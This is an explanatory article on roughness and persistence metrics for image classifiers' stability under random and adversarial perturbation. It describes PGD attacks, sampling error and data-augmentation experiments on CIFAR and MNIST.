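# Roughness metrics for the stability of image classifiers under perturbation

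## What it means for a classifier to be rough

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "stop sign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A network can label ordinary test pictures very accurately and still change its answer when a picture is altered too slightly for a person to notice. A roughness metric measures how irregular the classifier's decisions are around real images.

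People usually compute a roughness metric to save work. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, wanted an indicator that would rate a network's resistance to attack without the need to run the attacks. Such an indicator is a proxy, which people measure in place of the quantity that matters, on the assumption that the two rise and fall together. That assumption needs most care where a wrong label has physical consequences, as in a vehicle's cameras.

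### Images, scores and boundaries

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. If we treat each number as a coordinate, the picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a slightly altered copy is a nearby point.

Pictures of this size come up often because two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, use them. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes. For driving, the common counterpart is GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has more than 50,000 images of road signs in 43 classes.

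For each image, the network computes one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. The decision boundary is the set of images where the margin is zero, so the top two classes tie. Crossing it changes the label. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) describes a classifier as a partition of image space into regions of constant label, with the decision boundary as the union of the regions' borders.

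The decision surface is the graph, over the space of all possible images, of the score that decides the label. Yu and colleagues set the surface's height at each image to the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. This difference is the margin when the classifier labels the image correctly and is negative when it mislabels the image, so the contour at height zero separates correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones.

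### Perturbations and how to measure them

A perturbation is a change to an image. For a CIFAR picture, it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers measure its size with a norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest size allowed under the chosen norm.

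The L∞ and L2 norms rank changes quite differently. Pixel values here run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness) in 255 steps, as in an ordinary image file. A common L∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows each of the 3,072 values to move by up to eight steps. A perturbation that moves every value by eight steps has an L2 length of about 1.74, whereas a common L2 radius is 0.5. A perturbation of L2 length 0.5 could move a single value by half the brightness range or every value by about two steps.

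Perturbations also differ in their source. Random noise is drawn without reference to the classifier. Natural corruption, such as blur, fog or rain on the lens, has structure but isn't designed to cause errors. An adversarial perturbation comes from searching for a change that makes the classifier err, and an adversarial example is an image that the classifier gets wrong after such a change within the allowed radius. Fawzi and colleagues report that random noise may have to be orders of magnitude larger than an adversarial perturbation to change the label.

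Norms are poorly suited to natural corruption. Raising every pixel value by a tenth of the range makes a stop sign look only slightly brighter to a person, but the L∞ change is more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the set of images within ε of the original as a definition of what an attacker may do. This definition is useful because it is explicit and repeatable, but Zhao warns against reading it as a theory of what looks similar to people.

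### Attacks and the risk they measure

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it central to both attack and training. PGD works on the loss, the number that training reduces and that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. It uses the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises.

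1. Start from a random point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the gradient, and move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the range a pixel can take.
4. Repeat the last two steps a set number of times, then start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

Each step of the attack computes xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))], where xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the true label, L is the loss, α is the step size and Π pulls the image back within the allowed radius. The testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) takes 100 steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255 by default. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps and three random starts on small greyscale pictures of clothing. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single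 step of length ε and tends to miss errors that a longer search finds.

Risk under attack is the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong after a stated attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right without an attack. Clean accuracy is much higher than robust accuracy, even for networks built to resist attacks. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 models with clean accuracies of 82% to 94% had robust accuracies of only 27% to 64% under attack at 8/255. The ten models in *Auto-ART*, taken from the public leaderboard RobustBench, have robust accuracies of 43.21% to 70.69%.

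These figures depend on the attack. PGD is a search, and as Zhao points out, it can miss errors that exist. Measured risk under attack is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the bound is close. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and for each image the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. But some later defences made gradients uninformative without removing the errors, so PGD overstated their robustness. Researchers now often prefer AutoAttack, a set of different attacks, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test.

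A related quantity, prediction-change risk, is the probability that the classifier labels some point within ε of an image differently from the image itself. The name goes back to *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), which separates this risk from risks that depend on the true label. The distinction matters because a classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly smooth, with a prediction-change risk of zero, but useless.

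Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove how the pieces fit together when there are two classes. Take the best error rate that any classifier could achieve on unaltered images as the baseline. Let E₀ be a classifier's excess over that baseline with no attack, Eᵣ its excess under the worst possible attack of radius r, and Bᵣ its prediction-change risk at that radius. Then

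½(E₀ + Bᵣ) ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + Bᵣ.

If a classifier errs two percentage points more often than the best possible one, and 10% of images have a differently labelled point within the radius, the worst attack raises its error rate to between 6 and 12 points above the baseline. Prediction-change risk is therefore a very good proxy, provided that someone also measures ordinary error. However, computing it exactly is impractical because it requires checking every point within the radius, in thousands of dimensions.

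### What exactly is rough

"Rough" can describe four different objects. One is the map from images to labels, which is constant inside each region and jumps at the boundary. This map has no useful slope, so its roughness can only mean how often nearby points have different labels. One such measure is decision-function roughness, the average share of random points at distance ε from an image that receive a different label from the image.

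The margin varies continuously with the image, so it has slopes and curvatures, which can differ even between images with the same label. For example, two images may both be labelled "truck" while the margin stays high in every direction around one and drops steeply around the other.

The loss is also a continuous function of the image, and much of the literature plots it instead of the margin. But where the network is confident and correct, the loss barely changes even when the margin does. Yu and colleagues show this with a ten-class example in which the nine wrong classes share one score. The loss is 1.46 when the true class leads them by 1, 0.15 when it leads by 4, and 0.02 when it leads by 6, after which it hardly changes. The loss can, however, show damage that doesn't change the label. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025)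 distinguish robustness to label change from robustness to loss change, which requires that no point within the radius raise the loss by more than a stated tolerance. A perturbation that lowers the network's confidence without changing the label can fail this stricter test.

Finally, the decision boundary itself can be flat, bent or folded, and its shape does not follow from the shape of the margin. Fawzi and colleagues draw two highly nonlinear score functions whose contours twist sharply everywhere except at height zero, where they are straight, so the decision boundary is flat.

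### The weights are a different space

All four of these objects are defined over the space of images. A large literature on "flat minima" instead studies how the loss changes when the weights change and the images stay fixed. The two are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary and their pictures look alike.

Yu and colleagues compared loss surfaces in weight space and image space for two networks of the same design (ResNet, a common architecture), one trained in the ordinary way and one trained against attacks. Both reached about 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but under attack at an L∞ radius of eight steps, the ordinary network scored 0.0% and the other 44.71%. The researchers plotted each surface by moving from a starting point along combinations of two directions and recording the loss at each point. In weight space, both surfaces were wide, flat valleys with no obvious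 difference between them. In image space, the ordinary network's surface had a small, sharp pit around the image, while the other's was broad and flat. The comparison covers one pair of networks and only two-dimensional slices, so it is stronger evidence against the idea that flatness in weight space guarantees robustness than for any general rule about image space. Image-space plots are still used; *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), for example, plots the loss along the gradient and one random direction, and treats a flatter plot as a sign of greater robustness.

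Weight-space flatness may still be related to robustness against attacks. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) argues that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to track robustness. It instead measures the flatness of the loss under attack, which does correlate with robustness. Walter and colleagues derive a bound that links flatness in the last layer's weights to a region around each image that is safe from attack. They also find that adversarial examples often end up in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

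Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, disputes the bound. Its derivation drops the slopes of the loss, which average to zero over the dataset at the end of training but need not be zero at any single image. In a small two-class counterexample, the loss rises by more than 210 times what the formula allows. A second objection is to scoring a classifier through its weights at all. Adding the same list of numbers to every class's row of last-layer weights shifts all the class scores equally, so the predictions don't change. When Opazo did this to trained CIFAR-10 networks, the flatness term grew a hundredfold while the predicted probabilities changed by less than one part in a trillion, so the term does not describe the classifier's behaviour on images.

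### Distance and irregularity

Even in image space, it is easy to confuse how far the boundary lies from the data with how irregular it is. In a two-dimensional example, the data lie along a horizontal line, and one classifier has a straight boundary one unit above it. A second classifier's boundary is a long, gentle wave that rises to 1.5 units above the line and sinks to 0.5, with crests so far apart that the nearest boundary point is always almost directly overhead. The average distance from the data is one unit for both boundaries, although the second is more irregular.

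With perturbations of radius 0.8, no point can reach the straight boundary, but about 37% can reach the wavy one. At radius 1.2, every point can cross the straight boundary, but only about 63% can cross the wavy one. The average distance to the boundary is the same in both cases, so the difference in prediction-change risk comes from the irregularity, which raises the risk at the smaller radius and lowers it at the larger one.

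Irregularity can also be harmless. If a row of tiny saw-teeth replaces the straight line, with its lowest points one unit up and its sides sloping at 60 degrees, the boundary becomes twice as long, however small the teeth, but its distance from the data hardly changes. Fawzi and colleagues make the general point that the distance between images and the boundary gives no insight into the boundary's shape.

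A classifier with a smoother boundary can be less stable than one with a more complicated boundary. Fawzi and colleagues imagine pictures of a single stripe, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, with an imperceptible brightness offset added to every pixel of the first class and subtracted from every pixel of the second. A linear classifier can use the offset to separate the classes without error, but its boundary, though flat, is so close to the pictures that a tiny change in brightness can move any of them across it. A classifier that detects the direction of the stripe needs a more complicated boundary and is far more stable under perturbation. Mądry and colleagues similarly conclude from trained networks that a boundary that avoids the whole neighbourhood of each image can be much more complicated than one that only separates the images, and that a network needs more capacity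 to learn it.

The metrics in use fall into a few families, set out here with risk under attack for comparison.

| Family | What it takes in | Access to the model | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-change rate | Images, a radius, random noise | Predicted labels | Share of noisy copies whose label differs |
| Noise tolerance | Images, noise of a chosen strength | Predicted labels | Noise level or radius that the label survives |
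| Slope | Images and their neighbourhoods | Class scores, usually gradients | Change in score per unit of distance |
| Curvature | Images and their neighbourhoods | Gradients or second derivatives | How fast the slope itself changes |
| Boundary size and complexity | Many images, sometimes the paths between them | Labels or class scores | A volume, a length or a measure of shape |
| Perturbation-free score | Unaltered images | Class scores or internal activations | One score for the model |
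| Risk under attack | Labelled images, a radius, an attack | Gradients, for PGD | Share of images misclassified |

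## Counting label changes under random noise

Prediction-change risk would be an excellent proxy, but computing it requires checking every point within the radius of every image. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) instead checks some of these points at random and counts how often the label changes. It calls the result decision-function roughness.

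To estimate R, the prediction-change risk of a classifier f at radius ε, they take s images x₁, …, xₛ and, around each image xᵢ, draw n random points yᵢ₁, …, yᵢₙ at a distance of exactly ε. Decision-function roughness is

r(f, ε) = (1/s) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[f(yᵢⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals one if the two labels differ and zero if they agree. The inner sum gives a label-change rate for each image, and the outer sum averages those rates. True labels play no part, so the images need no human labelling. A tester also needs only the network's answers, which makes the metric usable on a network whose weights are secret.

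Sampling error aside, r is a lower bound on R, and can be a very loose one. An image with one differently labelled point in a million adds a full count to R and almost nothing to r. The formulas therefore don't support the claim by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues that r approximates R when the images have many pixels and the sample is large.

### Drawing a random point

For a CIFAR image and an L2 radius, the procedure runs as follows.

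1. Run the network on the unaltered image and record the label.
2. Draw 3,072 independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve), divide each by the L2 length of the whole list, and multiply by ε.
3. Add this list to the image, run the network on the sum, and record whether the label has changed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n results, and divide the number of changes by n.
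5. Do the same for every image and average the rates.

Drawing the numbers from a normal distribution makes every direction equally likely, because the probability of drawing a given list depends only on its length. If the numbers were instead drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and the list scaled to length ε, directions towards the corners of a cube would be more likely.

The points at L∞ distance ε form the surface of a cube with sides of length 2ε. A uniform random point on that surface has one value, chosen at random, at exactly +ε or −ε, and the others are uniformly distributed between the two. *Geometry of ℓₚⁿ-balls* (Prochno, Thäle and Turchi, 2018) gives a theorem that covers both this cube and the L2 sphere. It shows that drawing independent values from a distribution that suits the norm, then dividing the list by its own norm, produces a uniform point on the surface of radius 1. For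 L∞, this means drawing 3,072 numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 and dividing them all by the largest absolute value, which sets that one value to ±1 and leaves the others uniformly distributed.

R is defined over the whole ball of points up to distance ε, whereas r uses only the shell at distance ε. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues justify using the shell by how volume is distributed in high dimensions. In n dimensions, the share of a ball's volume within a fraction ρ of its radius is ρⁿ. With n = 3,072 and ρ = 0.999, that share is under 5%, so more than 95% of the volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. The theorem that Prochno and colleagues present also shows that multiplying the perturbation by U^(1/3072), where U is a random number between 0 and 1, converts a shell point into a ball point. The median shortening is about 0.02%, so sampling the shell gives almost the same label-change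 rate as sampling the ball. This argument doesn't apply to R, because a single differently labelled point counts towards R however little volume surrounds it.

For the same reason, it makes little difference whether the noise is uniform on a shell or Gaussian. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues contrast their uniform noise with older sensitivity measures that add an independent normal value to every pixel value. If those values have standard deviation σ, the L2 length of the whole perturbation is usually within a percent or two of 55σ, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0018 is close to a random point on a shell of radius 0.1.

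At an L2 radius of 0.1, random noise typically moves each pixel value by less than half of one brightness step, so saving the noisy image as an ordinary image file would round about 72% of the values back to their originals.

### Clipping to valid pixel values

Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and noise pushes some of them outside this range. Testers usually clip these values, setting each to the nearest limit. Clipping also shortens the perturbation, as Rauber and Bethge (2020) point out in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*. If an overexposed sky puts 40% of a picture's values at exactly 1, about half of the changes to those values are upward, and clipping removes them. The squared length of the perturbation falls by about 20%, so its L2 length is about 0.89ε instead of ε. Without a correction, pictures with large white or black areas receive smaller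 perturbations than the rest, so their measured label-change rates are too low.

Enlarging the noise before clipping helps, but larger noise also loses more to clipping. Rauber and Bethge found an exact solution. Let δᵢ be the noise in pixel value i, gᵢ the room between that value and the limit in the direction of the noise, and η the factor by which to enlarge the noise. After clipping, the squared L2 length is

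Σᵢ min(η²δᵢ², gᵢ²).

This sum increases piecewise linearly with η², and the slope drops each time another pixel value reaches its limit. A program can sort the points where the slope drops, find the segment on which the sum reaches ε², and solve for η. In the sky example, η is about 1.12 if the other values do not reach their limits. The corrected points lie at exactly the right distance, but they no longer cover the shell evenly.

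L∞ noise stays closer to its stated size after clipping, because among thousands of values, at least one unclipped value has almost always moved by nearly ε. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues do not mention clipping or state n, so nobody could reproduce their roughness values exactly from the paper's text.

### Three images, 1,000 points each

Suppose that a network labels three images "truck", "cat" and "deer", and that a tester draws 1,000 points around each. All the noisy trucks remain trucks. Twelve of the noisy cats become dogs, and 288 of the noisy deer become horses. The label-change rates are 0, 0.012 and 0.288, so

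r = (0 + 0.012 + 0.288) / 3 = 0.100.

Almost all of this comes from the deer image, which must lie very near the boundary. Three images with 100 changes each would give the same r, but the network would then be moderately unstable on all three instead of very unstable on one. The rates for single images are therefore worth keeping along with the average.

In this example, r is 10%, but at least two of the three images have a differently labelled point within the radius, so the prediction-change risk R for these images is at least 67%. A tester can use the same 3,000 labels to report the share of images with at least one change. This share is a tighter lower bound on R than r is, but it grows with n, so it is hard to interpret unless n is also reported.

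The calculation does not depend on whether the network was right. If the "cat" picture really showed a dog, the twelve changes would be corrections but would still count as roughness.

### Sampling error

For one image, the standard error of a label-change rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). The error is 0.014 for the deer, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.32. For the cat it is 0.0034, and the interval is about 0.005 to 0.019.

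For the truck, the formula gives zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A better approach is to find the largest true rate that would not make this result surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no change in n points is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. With 1,000 points and no changes, the truck's true rate is probably below 0.3%. The bound applies only to random noise at this radius and does not rule out an adversarial example.

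The average also has its own error, because the images are themselves a sample. Its standard error, computed from the three rates, is 0.094. Treating the example as 3,000 independent trials gives 0.0055, which is 17 times smaller. This is a mistake because the 1,000 points around the deer mostly provide information about the deer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analyses the same mistake in tests of language models, where a tester may collect several answers to each question. The questions correspond to images and the repeated answers to noise points.

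Carried over to images, Miller's analysis splits the squared standard error of r into two parts:

SE² = (V + W/n) / s,

where V is the variance of the true rates from image to image and W is the average of p(1 − p) over the images. More points per image reduce only the second part. More images reduce both.

For example, suppose that 96% of images never change label and that the other 4% have change rates spread evenly between 0 and 50%. The true roughness is then 0.01. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the standard error of r is 0.0010 with one point per image, 0.0006 with ten and just under 0.0006 with 1,000, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the first ten points.

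This matters because the main reason to use a proxy is to save computation. With 1,000 points per image, the network has to run 1,000 times for each image. A 100-step PGD attack needs 100 runs plus 100 gradient calculations, each of which takes about as much computation as two runs, so the attack is equivalent to about 300 runs. Measuring roughness with 1,000 points therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as the attack it might replace. With ten points, it takes about a thirtieth as much as the attack and is almost as precise as with 1,000. A larger n is still useful for getting accurate rates for individual images.

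If a tester sees no label changes among n points around each of s images, the 95% upper bound on roughness for new images is about 3/s. The much smaller bound of 3/(sn) applies only to the images in the sample. For example, with 100 images and 1,000 points each, as many as 3% of all images could be completely unstable and the sample could still include none of them.

To compare two networks, Miller recommends testing both on the same items and analysing the differences item by item. Some images are close to the boundary for most networks, and this shared variation cancels when we subtract one network's rates from the other's. If each network's roughness has a standard error of 0.0010 and the rates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.0010 with pairing and 0.0014 without it.

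### The data-augmentation experiment

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues developed the metric to study data augmentation, which randomly alters training images so that the network learns from more varied pictures. They compared five newer methods with their classical augmentation, which combines cropping, horizontal flips, rotation and changes of up to a quarter in brightness, contrast and saturation.

- MixUp blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion.
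- Manifold MixUp does the blending on the network's internal activations.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another.
- CutOut blanks out a square 16 pixels wide.
- Diffusion-generated data replaces a training image with a synthetic one of the same class, made by a type of image generator called a diffusion model.

Earlier studies had reported that several of these methods improve robustness, but they had tested them together with classical augmentation. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues therefore trained networks with each method both alone and combined with classical augmentation. They also varied the augmentation probability, the chance that a given training image is altered, across ten values from 0.1 to 1.0. They used a ResNet-18 for every network and averaged each result over three training runs. This gave 110 augmented settings on CIFAR-10 and 90 on CIFAR-100, for which they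 had no diffusion-generated images, plus a baseline without augmentation on each dataset.

The attack used 100 steps of PGD at an L2 radius of 0.1 and an L∞ radius of 1/255. MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix, used alone, made the networks considerably more vulnerable than the baseline, and the effect grew with the augmentation probability. CutOut made them slightly more vulnerable, and diffusion-generated data slightly less. Classical augmentation greatly lowered the risk, and adding it to any of the other methods also improved robustness. The success reported earlier may therefore have come largely from the classical augmentation used alongside the other methods.

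The researchers then plotted risk under attack against roughness. The axes of their plots give these approximate ranges.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-function roughness | 0.003 to 0.010 | 0.010 to 0.045 |
| Risk under attack, L2 radius 0.1 | 50% to 90% | 70% to 95% |
| Risk under attack, L∞ radius 1/255 | 60% to 95% | 84% to 100% |
| Error without an attack | 4% to 18% | 20% to 40% |

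On 10,000 test images, a roughness between 0.003 and 0.010 has a standard error of at most about 0.001, whatever the value of n. The difference between the smoothest and roughest settings is therefore far too large to be sampling noise, though neighbouring settings may be indistinguishable.

The roughness radius in the main plots is probably 0.1, the same as that of the L2 attack, but this has to be inferred from the appendix. The appendix repeats the comparison at other roughness radii and lists five (0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2), but it contains only four rows of plots. From row to row, the top of the roughness axis rises from 0.001 to 0.010, 0.055 and 0.14 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.004 to 0.045, 0.20 and 0.375 on CIFAR-100. These increases of roughly ten, five and two times match the first four radii, and the main plots have the same range as the second row. The pattern also shows that roughness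 grows nearly in proportion to the radius when the radius is small, so a roughness value cannot be interpreted without its radius.

If the radii do match, we can check whether r approximates R. Whenever an attack turns a correctly labelled image into an error, it has found a point within the radius that the network labels differently. On CIFAR-10, the lowest risk under attack is about 50% and the highest ordinary error is about 18%, so R must be at least 32% for every network. The largest r is 1%, so r underestimates prediction-change risk by a factor of more than thirty and is useful as a proxy only if it ranks networks correctly.

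### Which augmentations were rough and vulnerable

The paper's appendix grades each augmentation on roughness, risk under attack and accuracy.

| Augmentation | Roughness | Risk under attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Low | Low | High |
| MixUp | High | High | Low |
| CutMix | High | High | Medium |
| CutOut | Medium | High | Medium |
| Manifold MixUp | Medium | Medium | Medium |
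| Diffusion-generated data | Medium | Low | Low |

Roughness correctly orders the methods at the extremes by their vulnerability to attack. MixUp and CutMix are rough and vulnerable, while classical augmentation is smooth and comparatively robust. In the middle, roughness fails to distinguish between CutOut and diffusion-generated data, which have the same roughness grade but opposite grades for risk under attack.

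The grades are coarse and don't always agree with the rest of the paper. In the main text, Manifold MixUp reduces robustness significantly and CutOut only slightly, but CutOut has the worse grade in the appendix. The exact order of the middle-ranked methods is therefore uncertain.

Raising the augmentation probability also changed the roughness of MixUp networks considerably, but it hardly affected networks trained with classical augmentation. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the methods that produce rough decision functions are also the most sensitive to how often they are applied.

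### The 2020 predecessor

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), a preprint that Eghbal-zadeh also co-wrote, first introduced the metric, with the same formula, as "prediction-change stress". The old name still appears in the 2024 paper's appendix, on some of the axes and in a table caption.

The preprint explains the name by analogy with mechanical stress, in which a force acting across an area deforms an object. It also relates the formula to the Laplacian, an operator that compares a function's value at a point with its average over a tiny surrounding sphere. Roughness also compares a centre with a sphere around it, but the Laplacian describes the limit as the sphere shrinks to nothing. For any image that isn't exactly on the decision boundary, a small enough sphere contains no label changes, so roughness tends to zero in that limit. It is informative only because its radius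 stays fixed. The 2024 paper drops the analogy.

The preprint's experiment used a larger network, ResNet-50, and tested it only on CIFAR-10. It compared classical augmentation, MixUp and images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. The team drew 1,000 points around each of the 10,000 test images at L2 radii from 0.25 to 2, and ran PGD at L2 radii of 0.25 and 0.5 with 10 or 100 steps. They also measured stress around 50,000 original training images and 50,000 augmented ones.

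MixUp again produced the roughest networks. At an augmentation probability of 0.1, the methods had almost the same stress around test images, but MixUp networks became rougher than the others as the probability rose. They were also the most vulnerable to attack, even though MixUp lowered ordinary error, so in this experiment roughness indicated a weakness that ordinary accuracy would have hidden. The GAN images barely affected ordinary error but gave some of the lowest risks under attack.

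Stress was much lower around the original training images than around test images, so measuring roughness on training data will make a network look smoother than it is. The differences between augmentations also shrank as the radius grew. In the 2024 plots for CIFAR-100, the roughest setting likewise has about four times the roughness of the smoothest at a radius of 0.01 and about twice at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, the ratio doesn't fall steadily.

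The comparison also depended on the strength of the attack. Using classical augmentation more often raised the risk under L2 attack when PGD ran for 100 steps, but not when it ran for 10. A proxy can therefore seem to agree with risk under attack partly because the attack was too weak to find the remaining errors.

### How much the correlation supports

The 2024 paper reports a "high correlation" between roughness and vulnerability, and the preprint describes it as strong, but neither gives a correlation coefficient. Readers have only the scatter plots and the coarse grades, which cannot show how often roughness would rank two networks wrongly.

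A coefficient computed from all the plotted points would also look more convincing than it should. The 110 augmented settings on CIFAR-10 come from only 11 training recipes, each used at ten probabilities, and neighbouring probabilities produce similar networks. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask many questions about one passage. In one such test, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

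Recipes with classical augmentation tend to be less vulnerable than those without it. If the two groups also differ in average roughness, the plot will show a clear upward trend even if roughness does not predict which networks within each group are more vulnerable. The researchers already have the data to compute separate coefficients for the two groups, which would show whether it does.

Ordinary accuracy could also produce part of the correlation. Unlike roughness, risk under attack depends on the true labels, so every image that a network mislabels before any perturbation counts towards that risk. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, note that this difference from roughness disappears when the network labels every unaltered image correctly, but these networks did not.

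Ordinary error has a modest direct effect on risk under attack. If an attack succeeds on 60% of the correctly labelled images in each of two networks with ordinary error rates of 5% and 18%, their risks under attack are 62% and 67%. That is a difference of five points, while the CIFAR-10 networks differ by about forty. An indirect effect is harder to rule out. A network that separates the classes poorly will make more errors and have more images near its boundary, which raises both roughness and risk under attack.

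Still, accuracy can't be the whole explanation. CutMix networks were more accurate than the baseline but also much more vulnerable, and their roughness was high. Diffusion-generated data lowered both accuracy and risk. Measuring roughness and risk only on correctly labelled images, and comparing networks of similar accuracy, would remove most of the doubt.

The experiment by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues cannot establish their claim that rough decision boundaries are key factors in vulnerability, because it changed the training data and measured both roughness and vulnerability as outcomes. Their third measurement suggests that some augmentations may make a network both rough and vulnerable by leading it to rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. For each augmented CIFAR-10 image, they looked for the most similar image in a pool of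 other augmented images, images built from robust features and images built from non-robust features. The nearest match was a non-robust image for 53% of MixUp images and 54% of CutMix images, compared with 13% for classical augmentation. Adding classical augmentation to MixUp brought its share down to 9%. If augmentations do have this effect, smoothing the network's response to random noise might lower its roughness without making it less vulnerable.

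The choice of networks also limits the evidence. The 2024 experiment used one architecture, and although the preprint found a similar pattern in ResNet-50, that is a deeper version of the same design. The attacks were far weaker than the usual tests, with an L∞ radius of 1/255, an eighth of the common one. The researchers chose radii just large enough to reveal differences. At 4/255, or at an L2 radius of 0.5, the attack defeated the CIFAR-10 networks on about 98% to 100% of images, which left almost no variation for roughness to predict.

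Neither experiment included adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. This is the most serious omission, because adversarially trained networks are the ones that keep a useful share of their accuracy at standard radii. An augmentation can also affect these networks quite differently. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reports tests on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 128/255, or about 0.5. Augmentation significantly raised robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training and averaging of the network's weights over the course of training. Methods that compose images spatially, as CutMix does, worked best. CutMix was among the roughest and most vulnerable methods in ordinary training, so an augmentation's roughness there is a poor guide to its value in adversarial training.

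## How much noise a prediction survives

Decision-function roughness measures how often the label changes at a fixed amount of noise. A tester can instead set a tolerable rate of label changes and look for the largest amount of noise that keeps changes within that rate. This gives a noise level for each image, and the tester doesn't have to choose a radius in advance.

### Stability and persistence

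Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, define the measure in two steps. Take a classifier C and an image x, which may be natural or adversarial, and make noisy copies x′ by adding an independent normal value with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The image is (γ, σ)-stable if

P[C(x′) = C(x)] ≥ γ,

which means that at least a share γ of the noisy copies keep its label. The image's γ-persistence is the largest noise level σ* such that the image is (γ, σ)-stable for every σ below σ*.

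Bell and colleagues generally set γ to 0.7, a choice they describe as arbitrary. An image's persistence is then the noise level up to which at least 70% of its noisy copies keep the label. A γ close to 1 would need far more copies, because the result would depend on rare label changes. Bell and colleagues find the persistence of one image by bisection.

1. Start with a lower noise level of 0.5 and an upper one of 1.5.
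2. Halve the lower level until at least 70% of the copies keep the label, and double the upper level until at most 70% do.
3. Try the midpoint. If more than 70% of the copies keep the label, the midpoint becomes the new lower level, and otherwise the new upper level.
4. Repeat step 3 until the share is close enough to 70% or the search reaches its step limit.

Testing ten noise levels with 1,000 copies each takes 10,000 runs of the network, about 33 times the computation of a 100-step PGD attack. The search can also overestimate σ*, because the definition requires stability at every level below σ* but the search checks only the levels it tries. If the share dips below 70% at low noise, recovers and then dips again, the search may miss the first dip.

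If the decision boundary is flat and lies at L2 distance d from the image, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the label. The share of noisy copies that keep the label is then Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This share equals 0.7 when σ is about 1.9d. Persistence near a flat boundary is therefore proportional to distance, and it adds information only where the boundary bends or where several boundaries are close.

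### Digits and goldfinches

The first experiments used MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Bell and colleagues took 200 images and attacked each one nine times, once towards each of the other digits. The resulting 1,800 adversarial examples tended to be much less persistent than 1,800 natural images.

They then compared networks of different sizes, using 300 natural and 300 adversarial images for each. This time the attack was L-BFGS, an optimisation method that looks for a small change to the image that produces a chosen wrong label. The distortion in the table is the L2 length of that change divided by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, so it measures the typical change per pixel, as σ does for noise. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights during training, and a convolutional network's channels are the filters it slides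 across the image.

| Network | Accuracy | Attack distortion | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.09% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, medium regularisation | 90.77% | 0.178 | 1.37 | 4.25 |
| One layer, strong regularisation | 86.89% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 97.31% | 0.086 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
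| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.61% | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
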